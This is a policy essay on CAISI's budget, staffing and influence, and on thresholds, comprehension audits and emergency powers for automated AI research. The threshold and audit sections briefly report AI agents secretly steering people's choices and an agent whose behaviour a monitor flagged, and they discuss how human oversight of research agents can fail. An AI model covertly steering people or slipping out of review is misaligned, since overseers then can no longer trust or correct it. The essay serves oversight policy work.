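IFP's cost per post is an average based on one salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. Its allowance for compute may also be too low for work on automated research, because testing whether a model can do several days of AI research means running it for several days, many times. The allowance is about $5.7 million a year for an office of 184 people, and less than $700,000 for an office with a budget of $10 million.

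IFP came to treat $84 million as a minimum. In its August report, it expects planning for automated research and managing the response to cost substantially more. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, puts the cost of a larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up.

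CAISI's staff of 22 can't do much of this. The Action Plan alone gives CAISI 15 tasks, according to a list by the America First Policy Institute, including testing Chinese models for bias and helping rewrite the government's playbooks for responding to cyberattacks. Posting one person at each of the five developers that have signed testing agreements would take almost a quarter of the staff, not counting anyone needed to test models.

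### The British comparison

News reports and think tanks often compare CAISI's funding with that of the UK's AI Security Institute, but their ratios conflict. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the America First Policy Institute at more than ten times.

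All three ratios can be right. The Associated Press uses CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer uses $15 million, which includes the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year. The America First Policy Institute compares all the money committed since each body began, which is $30 million for CAISI and more than $330 million for its counterpart. Now that the loan has run out, one-eighth is the best estimate of CAISI's annual budget relative to its counterpart's.

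IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as the UK does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs the same whichever government pays.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, since part of its work is classified. Still, the public evidence suggests that a foreign government's testers are finding more faults in American companies' models than the US government's own testers are.

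### H.R. 9363

Congress funds an office in two steps. An authorising law sets out what the office does and how much Congress may spend on it, and a separate appropriations law provides the money. CAISI has had appropriations but never an authorising law, so a commerce secretary could close it or give it a different job without asking Congress.

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give it one. He introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that vote. Like the other pending bills, the bill will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't passed. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, with endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it never became law. The committee's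 page, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), lists no action after the committee vote.

The text that went to the committee in June, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would do the following:

- establish the centre inside NIST and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032;
- let it test models from willing companies, in classified settings where necessary;
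- give its director a place in any White House process on AI policy, and the right to send advice directly to the National Security Council;
- stop governments from using what companies share to regulate the activity concerned;
- deny the centre any power to make or enforce rules;
- end the centre after five years unless Congress renews it.

The text doesn't mention automated AI research. The director could still study it, because the centre would have to track how American and foreign models compare on "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones", and the director would choose the milestones.

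Almost everyone who spoke about the $20 million thought it was too little. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know how much CAISI would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, also supported a higher figure. According to Transformer, the figure was low because a House rule keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling was $20 million.

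Obernolte's estimate of about $100 million matches the annual sum that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise for three years, according to FedScoop. The draft would have had large developers report serious incidents to CAISI, according to Axios. It would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and had it license the outside bodies that audit models. The FRONTIER Act would instead send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. If both bills passed as written in the summer, the engineers who understand incident reports would work in a different part of the department from the official who receives them.

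### Where the money could come from

Authorising $20 million or $100 million would not itself give CAISI any money. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the president asked Congress for $27 million, made up of a base of $11 million and $16 million more for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluation of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP notes that the administration prepared this request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The request is almost exactly what IFP estimates a "limited" CAISI would cost, which would run basic tests and have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

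The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for the Commerce Department in May on a party-line vote. Democrats had objected to its cuts to NIST, among other things, as SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Clears NASA Bill on Party-Line Vote* reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. When Congress hasn't passed a spending bill by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending, which would give CAISI about $10 million. If Congress hasn't passed a final bill by January, the new Democratic majorities will write it.

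These sums are small for the department. The Senate bill would give BIS, the export-control agency, $414.2 million, according to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is 41 times CAISI's appropriation.

The administration could also raise CAISI's budget without waiting for Congress. NIST's six laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion a year, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of it between projects. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take almost a tenth of the money they can move. Other laboratories would lose that money, possibly in a year when the House wants to cut NIST as a whole. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. This fund would be better suited to buying computers than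 to paying salaries, which recur every year.

Other agencies could buy tests from CAISI, which would bring in some money and show which agencies value the work. IFP considers this a stopgap that could not sustain even a limited CAISI.

The remaining option is private money. The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in two successive Congresses, would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation to take donations from companies and philanthropists and spend them on fellowships and joint projects. The companies with the most interest in donating are the ones CAISI tests, so it would be safer not to fund the testing with their money. IFP agrees that appropriations would still have to pay for CAISI's core work.

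### Hiring people whom the industry wants

Even with $84 million, CAISI would have to persuade about 160 more people to take a large pay cut. The general federal pay scale stops at $195,200, and the scale for senior executives stops at $250,600. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is above $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that senior researchers earn at least five times the federal cap.

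New recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies to avoid conflicts of interest. Someone who joined a frontier developer early could lose more from selling those shares than from the lower salary.

The rules for choosing candidates are less of an obstacle than they used to be. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lets departments hire AI specialists through 2028 without most of the usual procedures. It can also approve bonuses of up to half of an employee's salary, though the executive cap of $250,600 still limits total pay. OPM can allow pay above the cap for a few positions it designates as "critical", which could include some of CAISI's.

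H.R. 9363 would create another exception by letting the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Fifteen hires would be most of the staff in an office of 22, but 8% of the staff in IFP's office of 184. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15 and withdrew that one too.

CAISI can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and nonprofits can lend employees to an agency and share the cost, and other agencies can lend theirs without charge. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House Science Committee in July that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty" and that this required resources. But borrowed staff leave, and it takes years of measurements to notice that a company is steadily handing more research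 to its models.

To avoid the civil service pay rules, FAS proposes a national AI laboratory that Commerce would sponsor and a contractor would run. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory works this way, and such laboratories can pay more than the civil service. A small one would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent ones took about 18 months to set up. Commerce would still need its own experts to judge the contractor's work, so the laboratory could add to CAISI but not replace it.

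### Three heads in one year

CAISI's worst problems in 2026 came from turnover in its leadership, which more money would not have fixed. In April it got a new director, Collin Burns, a respected former researcher at Anthropic. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. CAISI needs to hire from a handful of companies, and anyone thinking of applying now knows that they could be removed within a week because of where they used to work.

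The office also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press. CAISI used to publish reports without revealing findings that should stay secret, such as a working method for breaking into power stations. Congress now has to decide whether to multiply CAISI's budget, though it can't read most of the office's recent work.

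### The June directive on Anthropic's models

Also in June, CAISI's own department issued the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 out of service. The controls were the strongest action the government had taken against an American frontier model, and they tested how much influence CAISI's knowledge had.

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. It describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department signed the order, apparently mattered less. Bessent and Wiles later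 pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an official at the National Economic Council argued for terms friendlier to the industry. CAISI had just as little influence when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The account relies partly on unnamed sources, and Fall may have been more persuasive in private than it suggests. The politicians' decision was not necessarily wrong. Export controls involve diplomacy and commerce as well as technical risk, and elected leaders should decide on them. The problem is that nobody had to hear CAISI's evidence before deciding, or explain afterwards why they had set it aside.

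This would matter more with automated research. A dangerous hacking tool is fairly easy to demonstrate to a Treasury secretary. Evidence that a company is losing oversight of its own research would more likely be a falling detection rate for planted sabotage or a shift in how the company divides its compute, and somebody has to explain why such a change is alarming. In June, the person best placed to explain this was not one of the decision-makers.

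### Two ways to divide the work

In its August report, IFP asks the White House to name Commerce the lead department on frontier AI technology and to say so in future executive orders, with CAISI as the central source of expertise and testing. The CDC, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would keep managing the dangers they know best but would draw on CAISI's tests instead of building their own teams of AI specialists. The NSA would in turn tell CAISI how much AI speeds up its codebreaking, as evidence of what models can do outside benchmarks.

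Commerce is a sensible home for CAISI because it already has the government's leading semiconductor experts, the officials who run export controls and the analysts who follow the AI industry. The objection is that Commerce exists to promote business and may not welcome a finding that an American company's best model is unsafe. Some members of the House Science Committee have therefore considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. Energy has experience with national security secrets and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. H.R. 9363 would allow a study of moving CAISI, but only to another part of Commerce.

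IFP thinks CAISI's autonomy matters more than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House official or a cabinet member, a say in export controls on AI products, and the power to sign contracts with frontier developers, for example to subsidise the compute their safety teams use. These contracts could weaken CAISI's autonomy, because an office that pays for part of a company's safety work has a reason to report that the work is going well. The staff who sign the contracts should therefore not also run the tests.

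President Trump chose a different arrangement on 4 October 2026, when he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. None of its six named participants works at Commerce. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, director of OPM (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent will also take part (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

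The Force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role is due about 1 February 2027. The Force will also review how companies report AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

The Force will have to find the technical knowledge that IFP's plan starts with and connects to people in power. But it does have the power that CAISI lacked in June, since it answers to the president and Wiles, and within days of its creation it was telling AI companies they had to report incidents. Kupor's agency also controls the exceptions to federal pay limits that CAISI needs. If the Force adopted CAISI as its technical staff and Kupor approved higher salaries, the Force could help CAISI more than H.R. 9363 would.

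But a coordinating body led by people with other jobs can't test models itself. It could turn to the intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees, which are used to secrecy and mostly study foreigners. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter for executive secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

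### Independence and access

By November CAISI had closer ties to the White House. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The former officials did not say which office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

The June directive is a good argument for the change. Test results are of little use if they don't leave NIST, and an office that the president's staff know and rely on may find it easier to get money. The UK's institute has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence than CAISI, partly because its people are already present when decisions are made. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

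Critics fear, with some reason, that the White House will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry, which it has largely trusted to police itself. The same administration dismissed Burns and stopped the publications. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Staff who report to his office may therefore hesitate to pass warnings on. An informal channel also leaves no record, so if CAISI told an aide that a company had lost track of what its research agents were doing, and the aide did nothing, Congress might never learn of the warning.

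Both sides have a point, and the British case suggests that an office can be close to power and still be useful to outsiders. Its closeness seems to matter less than whether anyone else can see its advice. If CAISI put its advice in writing and copied it to the congressional committees that oversee it, the evidence would reach the White House quickly and be harder to suppress. A director with a fixed term could deliver bad news with less fear of dismissal. Requiring CAISI to publish its assessments after a set delay, with dangerous details removed, would let researchers check its methods.

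H.R. 9363 covers only the first half of this. It would write the director's direct access to the National Security Council into law, and Congress could find out whether the director had used it. But the June text lets the director decide whether to publish, and provides no fixed term or protection from removal. A director who wanted to publish an unwelcome finding could lose the job as quickly as Burns did.

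## Setting thresholds and plans in advance

If CAISI warned the White House that a company was losing track of its own automated research, officials there would need to know how serious a problem had to be before they acted, and what they would do. IFP wants them to decide both in advance with an if-then rule, which is its version of pacing.

Under that rule, officials and experts would name the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. The government would step in only if a company crossed a threshold, by encouraging it to move researchers and compute from that work to safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or wider use of existing models, such as serving more customers. IFP did not claim in August 2026 that any company had yet done enough to justify a reallocation.

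### How this differs from a pause

A general pause stops frontier research whether or not it has become dangerous, while IFP's rule could allow AI to progress much faster than it does today. IFP gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. A rule that kept jumps of that size from happening every day would still allow very rapid progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed four ways to pace a frontier developer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists them with the group's example numbers:

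- a temporary pause, during which all compute serves customers;
- minimum shares of compute, with 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a nine-month delay before a company may use a new model for AI research;
- a ceiling on risk, under which outside assessors hold each company to a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe.

The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of compute for making models more capable, which is close to a pause. The risk ceiling is most like IFP's rule, because it restricts a company only when its work becomes too dangerous. But a company that stayed at the ceiling for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, and assessors have no reliable way to measure such a probability.

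An if-then rule imposes little burden if the sceptics are right and research never speeds up much. But it works only if somebody notices when a company crosses the threshold. A reallocation could also reduce the American lead over foreign rivals, though by less than a pause of the same length would.

### What CAISI's guidelines would contain

IFP asks CAISI to write the guidelines with advice from AI developers (including foreign ones), chip companies and outside evaluators. They would cover:

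- thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that do AI research;
- the safeguard or release decision that follows when a model reaches a given level of capability or risk;
- how much human oversight automated research needs;
- preferred methods for aligning, securing and monitoring models;
- the division of resources between capability research and safety;
- lines of capability research that carry less risk;
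- a plan for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable.

The last item may be the hardest to write. A workable plan would probably move some compute to safety research and some to paying customers, since safety research mostly doesn't earn money. Researchers are harder to reassign than compute, because someone who has spent years making training runs faster may be of little immediate use in biosecurity.

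The guidelines would not be binding. IFP thinks they would be valuable mainly for making government and industry plan together for the "day after" a sudden rise in capabilities. As of early December 2026, CAISI does not appear to have published any such guidelines.

### What could serve as a threshold

One possible threshold is the speed of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. A speed limit could guard against dangers that nobody had thought to test for, but it would treat a large gain in mathematics the same as one in virology unless officials defined it more narrowly.

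A threshold for one dangerous capability is easier to justify, but it covers only a danger that someone has already identified. For example, Anthropic's policy as of March 2025 required stronger security before the release of a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

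Officials could also wait for an incident, which is harder to dispute than a forecast but comes after something has gone wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes an earlier warning sign: the time people take to review and fix the problems that automated monitors flag. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff reviewed 50 a week, roughly Anthropic's reported rate, reviewing them all would take almost two years. Staff could work faster in an emergency, but a sharp rise in the delay would still show that human review was failing.

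The remaining candidate is a loss of human understanding, which comprehension audits are meant to detect.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic already has a speed threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold requires AI to have caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In autumn 2026, METR came close to testing whether this had happened.

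METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR had scores for unreleased models, which helps explain why it found a speed-up that Epoch AI's public index had not shown.

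These numbers are not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The interval includes values above and below 2, and the threshold depends on the cause of the speedup as well as its size. If AI accounted for 60% of the extra speed, for example, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.54 times the old rate.

People who knew the evidence well disagreed about what it showed. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold "has already been crossed". Later in November, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had announced only that it might soon meet its definition.

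Crossing the threshold might not change much. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the version of the policy introduced in February 2026 as a "plan of action, not a set of commitments", and Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. He thinks its most important promises are to publish regular risk reports, maintain a safety roadmap and give senior executives and the board a veto over big advances in capability. But he found nothing in it likely to constrain the company much. IFP, by contrast, wants staff and compute to be reassigned when a threshold is crossed.

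### Comprehension audits

Nobody knows what level of automation is too much, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tied its published automation figures to any limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing directly whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Human approval alone is weak evidence of understanding. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people picked that option 86% of the time.

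A comprehension audit is like the oral defence of a thesis. Auditors, preferably outsiders who spend months inside the company, follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. They pick a piece of work, such as a new training method, at random or because few people seem to have looked at it closely. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

The team has to explain how the work was designed, what it does, how it fails and what the experiments showed. Members may use AI to find and display documents but not to produce answers. Each important aspect must have at least one member who understands it now and understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't do that yet.

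Suppose AI agents have rewritten the software that selects training data, and test scores have gone up. If nobody on the team can say what the new software removes, the team fails. The company must hold back every system that depends on the software, including internal ones, until the team can show it understands the work. A team with a smaller gap in its understanding gets a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, a department loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Companies may not punish individuals for a failure, so staff have less reason to bluff.

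The number of audits needed depends on how widespread the problem is. If a share *f* of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a quarter of projects failing, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. With 5% failing, 17 audits would do so only 58% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. A modest programme could therefore detect a widespread problem at a company but might miss one confined to a single team, which would be serious if that team built the monitoring system. Auditors would therefore also choose some projects based on signs of risk.

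Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining human attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the three quarters to June 2026. Where they detected no AI use, people other than the author still reviewed about 80% of accepted code changes. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, mostly with automated tools, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Among projects active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

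Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. But regular contributors who used AI were typically submitting about three times as much code. Three times the code at 36% of the comment rate gives roughly the same number of comments as before, so reviewers may be putting in the same effort but spreading it over far more code. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes. Comments are also an imperfect measure of understanding, and frontier developers may review their code differently.

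No frontier developer has tried a comprehension audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give embedded evaluators access, but not to let them test what staff understand. Passing an audit would also be weak evidence that a system is safe, since a team can fully understand a system that is unsafe to build.

### From signal to decision

A November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, is useful for checking whether a threshold could work in practice. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers argue that the government needs three capacities: situational awareness to detect and understand new risks, policy agility to change rules quickly, and incident response to contain harm.

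Suppose CAISI had already issued its guidelines by 2026, and had used them to ask any company whose progress had doubled because of AI to move part of its research compute to safety. The table shows each step in applying that threshold. The only known duration comes from METR's investigation.

| Step | Who acts | Authority in December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores start to rise faster | Company staff | None needed | Probably months, because a trend needs several models |
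| Somebody confirms the trend | METR or another outside evaluator | The company's invitation | 11 weeks |
| Officials learn of it | Company tells CAISI | No federal law requires it | No deadline |
| Agencies advise the White House | CAISI and other agencies | The president's general power to direct them | About a week with a plan ready (assumed) |
| Somebody decides | The president | Can ask, but has no clear power to order a reallocation | Days (assumed) |
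| Staff and compute move | The company | Its own consent | Weeks or months (assumed) |

Finding out what is happening takes up much of this time. At twice the old pace, a company makes 22 weeks' worth of progress during an 11-week investigation. Evaluators already inside the company who updated their estimate every month could shorten the delay.

Changing policy quickly is a bigger problem, because normal procedures are very slow. A federal rule can take two to three years from proposal to final form, according to Egan and colleagues. Agencies can skip the usual public comments if they have "good cause", but only for rules that a law already lets them write. Congress can move fast in a crisis. It enacted the CARES Act, the main relief law of the early Covid-19 pandemic, slightly over a week after negotiations began. But faster improvement in AI benchmark scores is unlikely to create the same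 urgency.

Existing emergency powers are poorly suited to automated AI research. The National Emergencies Act gives access to more than 130 powers in other laws but creates none itself. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, which would be hard to show for research done in San Francisco. The Defense Production Act, the basis of the 2024 survey, covers domestic industry, but its main provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025 and Congress had not renewed them by 1 November that year.

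Pending bills would create emergency powers designed for AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model. Pistillo and colleagues also point to the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, which would give emergency authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. But a power to stop dangerous work does not include the power to decide what a company's researchers do next.

Stopping a single experiment can be much quicker. Pistillo and colleagues describe a September incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to stop the run. It did so after another two and a half hours, though agents can do a lot in that time.

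A good plan would treat an emergency stop separately from a reallocation. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments, developers and data-centre operators prepare ways to pause specific research workloads. For reallocation, which is the slower decision, Egan and colleagues recommend playbooks that list the government's legal powers and the officials who must be told about a problem. They also want agencies and companies to rehearse together, and a standing board that investigates AI incidents and has the power to demand evidence. Their model for the board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, lacked that power and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

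### Arbitrary, gamed or late

Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Many took the risk from automated research seriously but doubted that anyone could define good red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the danger that motivated it. IFP replies that a concrete threshold may let people with opposing views agree on a rule. Someone who thinks a tenfold acceleration is impossible gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if it happens.

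Companies can also move their own thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each level of its safety standards before it reached the level below. In May 2025 it released a model at the third level without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version contained thresholds for the fourth level. A threshold in CAISI's guidelines would be more stable because a company could not edit it.

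But companies would still control most of the evidence. In METR's investigation, Anthropic redacted much of the material, and a planned check on how much compute went to safety was dropped midway. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publication, but it doesn't apply to a confidential report to CAISI.

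The guidelines could reduce the risk of acting too late by setting the standard of proof in advance. If a company had to act once nobody could rule out a doubling, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes a doubling, would have been enough in November, at least on speed. If the government had to be 95% confident of a doubling, it would still be waiting. The first standard would cause more false alarms, so it should trigger only small steps at first, such as closer monitoring and a draft plan for reallocation.

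### Who could order a reallocation

IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a reallocation of resources across companies, agencies and markets. But it leaves open whether the government should try to influence where those resources go, and it proposes incentives rather than orders.

Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to issue such orders could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favoured company. The administration's quarrels with Anthropic in 2026 make that concern realistic. A law could reduce the risk by applying one published threshold to every company, requiring independent confirmation that a company had crossed it, and letting the company appeal to a court.

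Incentives avoid that danger but cost money. The government could offer tax breaks, prizes or free compute for safety research, which Chan, Winter and colleagues list among the options. A frontier developer would change course only if such offers were worth more than the advantage it expects from faster research. CAISI's $10 million budget would be far too small for that, so Congress would have to approve the money before anyone crossed the threshold.

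## Intelligence on foreign AI development

Before asking an American company to slow a dangerous line of research, US officials would want to know how close Chinese developers were to the same point. Chinese developers are not required to report incidents to the US government and do not host its evaluators, so officials have to rely on public sources and intelligence agencies.

In its August report, the Institute for Progress asks the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to devote more of their collection to Chinese AI. The targets it lists are regulators, laboratory executives, research leads, the laboratories' computer systems, IT service companies and chip companies.

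### What each kind of source can show

Officials would ask much the same questions about a Chinese developer as about an American one: how much compute it has, how good its unreleased models are, how much of its research AI does, and whether anyone is checking the results. Some of the answers are public, because Chinese companies publish papers and release models that anyone, including CAISI, can download and test. But a company may keep a better model for its own researchers, and then comparing released models would make the American lead look bigger than it is.

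Human sources are the best guide to intentions. A research lead could tell a CIA officer that managers plan to let AI agents choose the experiments, or that the safety review is a formality. But such sources are hard to recruit, see only their own part of the company, and may exaggerate to seem more valuable.

Intercepted communications and access to a company's computers could provide figures that no human source would remember accurately, such as how the company divides its compute. An agency could in principle collect the same metrics that Chan and colleagues want from American developers, but it would get only fragments and could lose access whenever the company changed its software.

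Satellite photographs show buildings, power equipment and cooling systems. Infrared sensors add evidence that a site is running, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the cooling system has to release outside.

In supply-chain accounting, analysts add up the chips a country has made, bought and smuggled in, subtract those that have failed or left the country, and compare the result with the number of chips they can locate in known data centres. A registry of US chip sales would supply part of the data.

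The result can be very uncertain. Suppose analysts think a country has 150,000 advanced chips but can locate only 110,000. The other 40,000 may be in a hidden data centre or may not exist. If each total has a standard error of 15% and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 28,000. Errors alone would then produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the gap is a weak basis for accusing another government of breaking an agreement.

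IFP compares this work to the way US agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. Unlike nuclear material, however, chips can be used remotely from another country. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model when IFP wrote, on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A count of the chips in China, however accurate, would not include chips used this way.

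### From megawatts to chips

If analysts know how much power a data centre uses, they can estimate how many chips it holds. At Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, about 200,000 chips drew about 300 megawatts (MW). That is 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including cooling and everything else on the site. A foreign site drawing 100 MW would therefore hold about

100,000 kW / 1.5 kW ≈ 67,000 similar chips.

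The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Newer chips may each use more power, and a better cooling system may waste less. Photographs also show a site's power capacity better than its actual power use. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time; the alternative values are illustrative.

| Assumption about the 100 MW site | Estimated chips |
|---|---|
| Same power per chip as Colossus (1.5 kW) | 67,000 |
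| 1.2 kW per chip | 83,000 |
| 2 kW per chip | 50,000 |
| 1.5 kW per chip, but only 70% of the 100 MW in use | 47,000 |

The amount of compute also depends on which chips the site uses, not just how many. If they did half as much work per watt as those at Colossus, the site would have half the compute for the same power.

The biggest gap is in knowing what the chips are being used for. The same 67,000 chips could train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building would look the same in satellite images. Changes in power use help a little, since customer demand tends to fall at night while a large training run can continue at a steady rate for weeks. But automated research relies heavily on AI agents, and running an agent for a researcher is the same kind of computation as running one for a customer, so a site full of research agents could easily be mistaken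 for a busy commercial service.

IFP reports that leading AI companies now use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve customers. If this site followed that pattern, more than 33,000 of its chips would be used for development. But an industry pattern is poor evidence about one building, which might belong to a cloud company with hundreds of clients. To learn how the chips are used, an agency would need somebody inside the company or a copy of its work schedule.

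### One organisation for Chinese technology

Since no single source is enough, IFP proposes a joint organisation for Chinese technology targets. Staff from different agencies would work in the same place, under common leadership and on shared computer systems, so that they could combine reports that mean little on their own. For example, a CIA source might hear that a developer has rented a building, the NSA might intercept a message about an order for cooling equipment, and a satellite analyst might notice that the building has become hot.

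Analysts of Chinese technology across the agencies would also get access to all the raw intercepts and source reports on these targets, because an officer who doesn't know machine learning may leave the most important detail out of a summary. IFP would have the agencies hire private AI specialists on contract to help interpret the material. These specialists would need security clearances and some financial checks, since one with shares in an American developer could gain from a report that made China look dangerously close.

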